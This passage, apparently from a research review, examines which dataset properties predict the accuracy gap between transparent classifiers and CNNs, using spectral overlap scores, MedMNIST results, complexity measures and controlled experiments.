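3. Use these densities to give each pair of classes a similarity between 0 (no overlap) and 1 (identical).
4. Treat the classes as points in a network, with the similarities as the strengths of the links, and compute the network's eigenvalues. These numbers are small if one can split the classes apart by cutting only weak links.
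5. Combine the jumps between successive eigenvalues into one score, giving more weight to jumps that come late in the sequence and carrying the largest jump so far forward.

With two classes, the eigenvalues are 0 and twice the similarity, and the score equals the similarity. The score for deer and dogs from CIFAR-10, for example, is 0.39.

On six ten-class datasets, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with AlexNet's error rate, 0.94 with ResNet-50's, and 0.95 with that of Xception, another CNN. With raw pixels in place of the compressed images, the correlation with AlexNet's error rate fell to 0.70. An older measure, the number of training images per pixel value, had a correlation of 0.64. With six datasets, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so neither 0.70 nor 0.64 is significant.

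A score that predicts a CNN's errors this well may not predict the accuracy gap. Branchaud-Charron and colleagues also report the error of a nearest-neighbour classifier on the autoencoder's outputs, so their results show how a simple rule compares with AlexNet on the same datasets. The nearest-neighbour classifier is not transparent, however, because the autoencoder is a deep network.

| Dataset | Overlap score | Nearest neighbour | AlexNet | Gap in points |
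|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.11 | 96.1% | 99.4% | 3.3 |
| notMNIST (printed letters) | 0.72 | 84.5% | 95.1% | 10.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 38.2% | 82.1% | 43.9 |
| SVHN | 1.15 | 47.5% | 91.8% | 44.3 |
| CompCars (makes of car) | 2.93 | 33.2% | 30.3% | −2.9 |
| STL-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.07 | 22.0% | 31.4% | 9.4 |

The gap is widest in the middle of the table and small at both ends. We calculate a correlation of about −0.3 between the overlap score and the gap, but six datasets are too few to distinguish that from zero. CompCars and STL-10 have about 500 training images per class, so AlexNet does badly on them too. When Branchaud-Charron and colleagues cut CIFAR-10 to 500 images per class, AlexNet's error rose from 18% to 42% and the overlap score rose from 1.10 to 2.59.

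*Dataset Complexity Assessment Based on Cumulative Maximum Scaled Area Under Laplacian Spectrum* (Li, Togo and colleagues, 2022) refines the score by also using the size of the eigenvalues. Its best correlations rose to between 0.95 and 0.97, but these results come from the same six datasets and three CNNs.

*Efficient Image Dataset Classification Difficulty Estimation for Predicting Deep-Learning Accuracy* (Scheidegger, Istrate and colleagues, 2018) used thirteen datasets, all resized to 32 by 32 pixels. One of its measures of difficulty, the silhouette score, compares an image's average distance a to its own class with its average distance b to the closest other class. If a is smaller, the score is 1 − a/b, so distances of 8 and 10 give 0.2. The best version of this score explained only 31% of the variation in the accuracy of ResNet-20, a small CNN. Grouping the images automatically and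 comparing the groups with the labels predicted accuracy no better.

Training a tiny network with three convolutional layers worked much better, predicting about 95% of the variation after only a few passes through the data. This does not strictly meet the requirement of working before training, but it takes little compute. The gap could be estimated in the same way, by training a linear classifier and a tiny CNN on part of a new dataset and subtracting their accuracies, though Scheidegger and colleagues did not try this.

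### MedMNIST as a natural experiment

In *MedMNIST v2*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021) converted twelve sets of medical images to 28 by 28 pixels. Resolution therefore cannot explain differences in the gap between these sets, though some are in colour and so have three times as many values per image. Yang and colleagues tested ResNets and auto-sklearn, which searches a standard software library for the best classical method and settings. Auto-sklearn received the pixels as a flat list. It can combine several models, so its result is at best partly transparent.

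The table compares it with ResNet-18 on eleven of the twelve sets, excluding ChestMNIST because its images can have several labels.

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Auto-sklearn | ResNet-18 | Gap in points | Log-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreastMNIST | 2 | 546 | 80.3% | 86.3% | 6.0 | 0.44 |
| RetinaMNIST | 5 | 1,080 | 51.5% | 52.4% | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 2 | 4,708 | 85.5% | 85.4% | −0.1 | −0.01 |
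| DermaMNIST | 7 | 7,007 | 71.9% | 73.5% | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| BloodMNIST | 8 | 11,959 | 87.8% | 95.8% | 8.0 | 1.15 |
| OrganCMNIST | 11 | 13,000 | 82.9% | 90.0% | 7.1 | 0.62 |
| OrganSMNIST | 11 | 13,940 | 67.2% | 78.2% | 11.0 | 0.56 |
| OrganAMNIST | 11 | 34,581 | 76.2% | 93.5% | 17.3 | 1.50 |
| PathMNIST | 9 | 89,996 | 71.6% | 90.7% | 19.1 | 1.35 |
| OCTMNIST | 4 | 97,477 | 60.1% | 74.3% | 14.2 | 0.65 |
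| TissueMNIST | 8 | 165,466 | 53.2% | 67.6% | 14.4 | 0.61 |

The gap in percentage points has a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of the training-set size and 0.52 with the number of classes. With eleven datasets, only the first correlation is statistically significant. When the gap is measured in log-odds, the correlations are 0.56 and 0.59, and neither is statistically significant.

The gaps may be wider on large training sets because a CNN gains more from extra data than classical methods do, as the learning exponents suggest. But auto-sklearn may also have done worse on those sets because it ran out of time. Yang and colleagues limited its search to between two and six hours, and TissueMNIST got only three times as much search time as BreastMNIST despite having about 300 times as many training images.

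Across the three organ sets, the gap ranges from 7 to 17 points even though the number of classes stays the same. All three sets show the same 11 organs in the same CT scans, sliced in different directions. The set with the widest gap also has more than twice as many training images as either of the others.

Newer deep networks change some of these gaps considerably. *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026) reports results at 28 by 28 pixels. *MedMamba* (2024) reports results for a different network design, whose gains may partly come from larger inputs. Both still compare their results with the auto-sklearn scores from 2021.

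| Dataset | Auto-sklearn | ResNet-18 | 2026 encoder | *MedMamba*, small version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | 71.6% | 90.7% | 88.9% | 95.5% |
| DermaMNIST | 71.9% | 73.5% | 78.0% | 75.8% |
| OCTMNIST | 60.1% | 74.3% | 78.6% | 92.9% |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 85.5% | 85.4% | 91.5% | 93.6% |
| RetinaMNIST | 51.5% | 52.4% | 52.5% | 54.5% |

When *MedMamba* replaces ResNet-18 in the comparison, auto-sklearn goes from a tie to a deficit of 6 to 8 points on PneumoniaMNIST, and the gap on OCTMNIST more than doubles. The two datasets with the most training images still have the widest gaps of the five.

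### Comparing the predictors

The next table lists the main candidates alongside the largest possible gap for Tsetlin machines and logic-gate networks. It also includes a measure of visual complexity from *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (Aczel, Vettor and colleagues, 2025). The measure is the size of a single PNG file containing the dataset's images, divided by the size of the uncompressed data. Plain backgrounds compress better than cluttered ones, so a higher ratio roughly indicates more clutter. The intrinsic dimensions are estimates with k = 10.

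| Dataset | Values per image | Classes | Compression ratio | Intrinsic dimension | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 10 | 0.16 | 12 | 0.65 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 10 | 0.40 | | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10 | 0.70 | 25 | 13.7 |
| SVHN | 3,072 | 10 | 0.53 | 18 | 23.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 100 | 0.70 | 22 | 47.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12,288 | 200 | | | 86.7 |
| ImageNet-32 | 3,072 | 1,000 | | 43 (full-size images) | 93.9 |

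Resolution is the weakest predictor, because four of the datasets have images of the same size but gaps that range from 14 to 94 points. The number of classes puts the last three datasets in the right order but doesn't separate the first four. Compression ratio and intrinsic dimension both rank MNIST lowest, but neither predicts the large increase in the gap from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, because the images are about equally complex and only the labels are finer.

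SVHN is harder to rank because its position depends on the transparent classifier. Rohlfs's linear classifier trails ResNet-18 by 73 points on SVHN and 54 on CIFAR-10. The logic-gate design by Park and colleagues does better on SVHN than on CIFAR-10, so the best score on CIFAR-10 is higher only because other groups developed stronger models for it. Intrinsic dimension ranks the two datasets correctly for Park's design but not for the linear classifier, and no measure of the dataset alone can be right for both.

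The table has no column for within-class variation because nobody has measured it comparably across these datasets. Averaging the images in each class would be a start, since more variation makes the average blurrier, but clutter also blurs it.

Image type and number of classes together therefore best describe the gaps in the table. Among datasets with ten classes, the gap is wider for photographs than for centred objects on blank backgrounds, and among photographs it grows with the number of classes. We chose this description after seeing the gaps, so it still needs testing on other datasets.

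### Why eight benchmarks cannot support a regression

The obvious next step would be a regression, which fits a weight to each property so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the observed gaps. The main obstacle is that the properties rise together. Suppose three invented datasets have clutter of 1, 2 and 3, variation of 1, 2 and 3, and gaps of 10, 20 and 30 points. Multiplying clutter by ten fits the gaps perfectly, but so does multiplying variation by ten, or multiplying each by five and adding the results. For a new dataset with clutter of 3 and variation of 1, these rules predict gaps of 30, 10 and 20 points, and the first three datasets can't show which rule is right.

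Eight datasets are also too few to test five properties. Replacing the properties with random numbers would still explain 71% (5/7) of the variation in the gap on average. The datasets also aren't independent, because ImageNet-32 and Tiny-ImageNet both come from ImageNet, and the two CIFAR sets come from the same collection of photographs.

*Class-wise Autoencoders Measure Classification Difficulty And Detect Label Mistakes* (2024) compared its difficulty scores with the best published accuracy on 19 datasets, from MNIST to satellite pictures. Extending this comparison to the accuracy gap would require a transparent classifier trained in the same way on all 19.

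Controlled experiments change one property at a time, so they can separate the effects of properties that otherwise rise together. The next table shows their results for each property.

| Property changed | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| Resolution | no direct test; a linear classifier barely changed on CIFAR-10, while CNNs trained on larger ImageNet pictures improved |
| Number of classes, 100 to 400 Telugu symbols | widens from 14 to 27.5 points for logistic regression |
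| Clutter, photographs behind MNIST digits | widens by 2 to 16 points, depending on the transparent classifier |
| Within-class variation, rendered objects on plain backgrounds | raw-pixel accuracy falls from nearly perfect to about 30%, while the best CNNs barely change |
| Intrinsic dimension, generated dogs | unknown, since the test used only ResNet-18 |

Within-class variation has the largest effect in the table, and this effect appears even without extra classes or clutter. That makes it the strongest candidate for a cause, although there is no good measure of it for the benchmarks. The effect sizes are not strictly comparable, because there is no common scale for comparing an increase from 100 to 400 classes with a given amount of rotation.

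The effects also don't add up. On MNIST digits, rotation widened the linear classifier's gap by 38 points and photographic backgrounds widened it by 16, but both together widened it by only 22, because the CNN's accuracy also fell. A regression that adds a fixed number of points for each property would predict 54. One could measure how each property changes the effect of the others by rendering the same objects in 16 datasets, one for each combination of few or many classes, plain or cluttered backgrounds, fixed or varied poses, and small or large images. The four properties would then vary independently.
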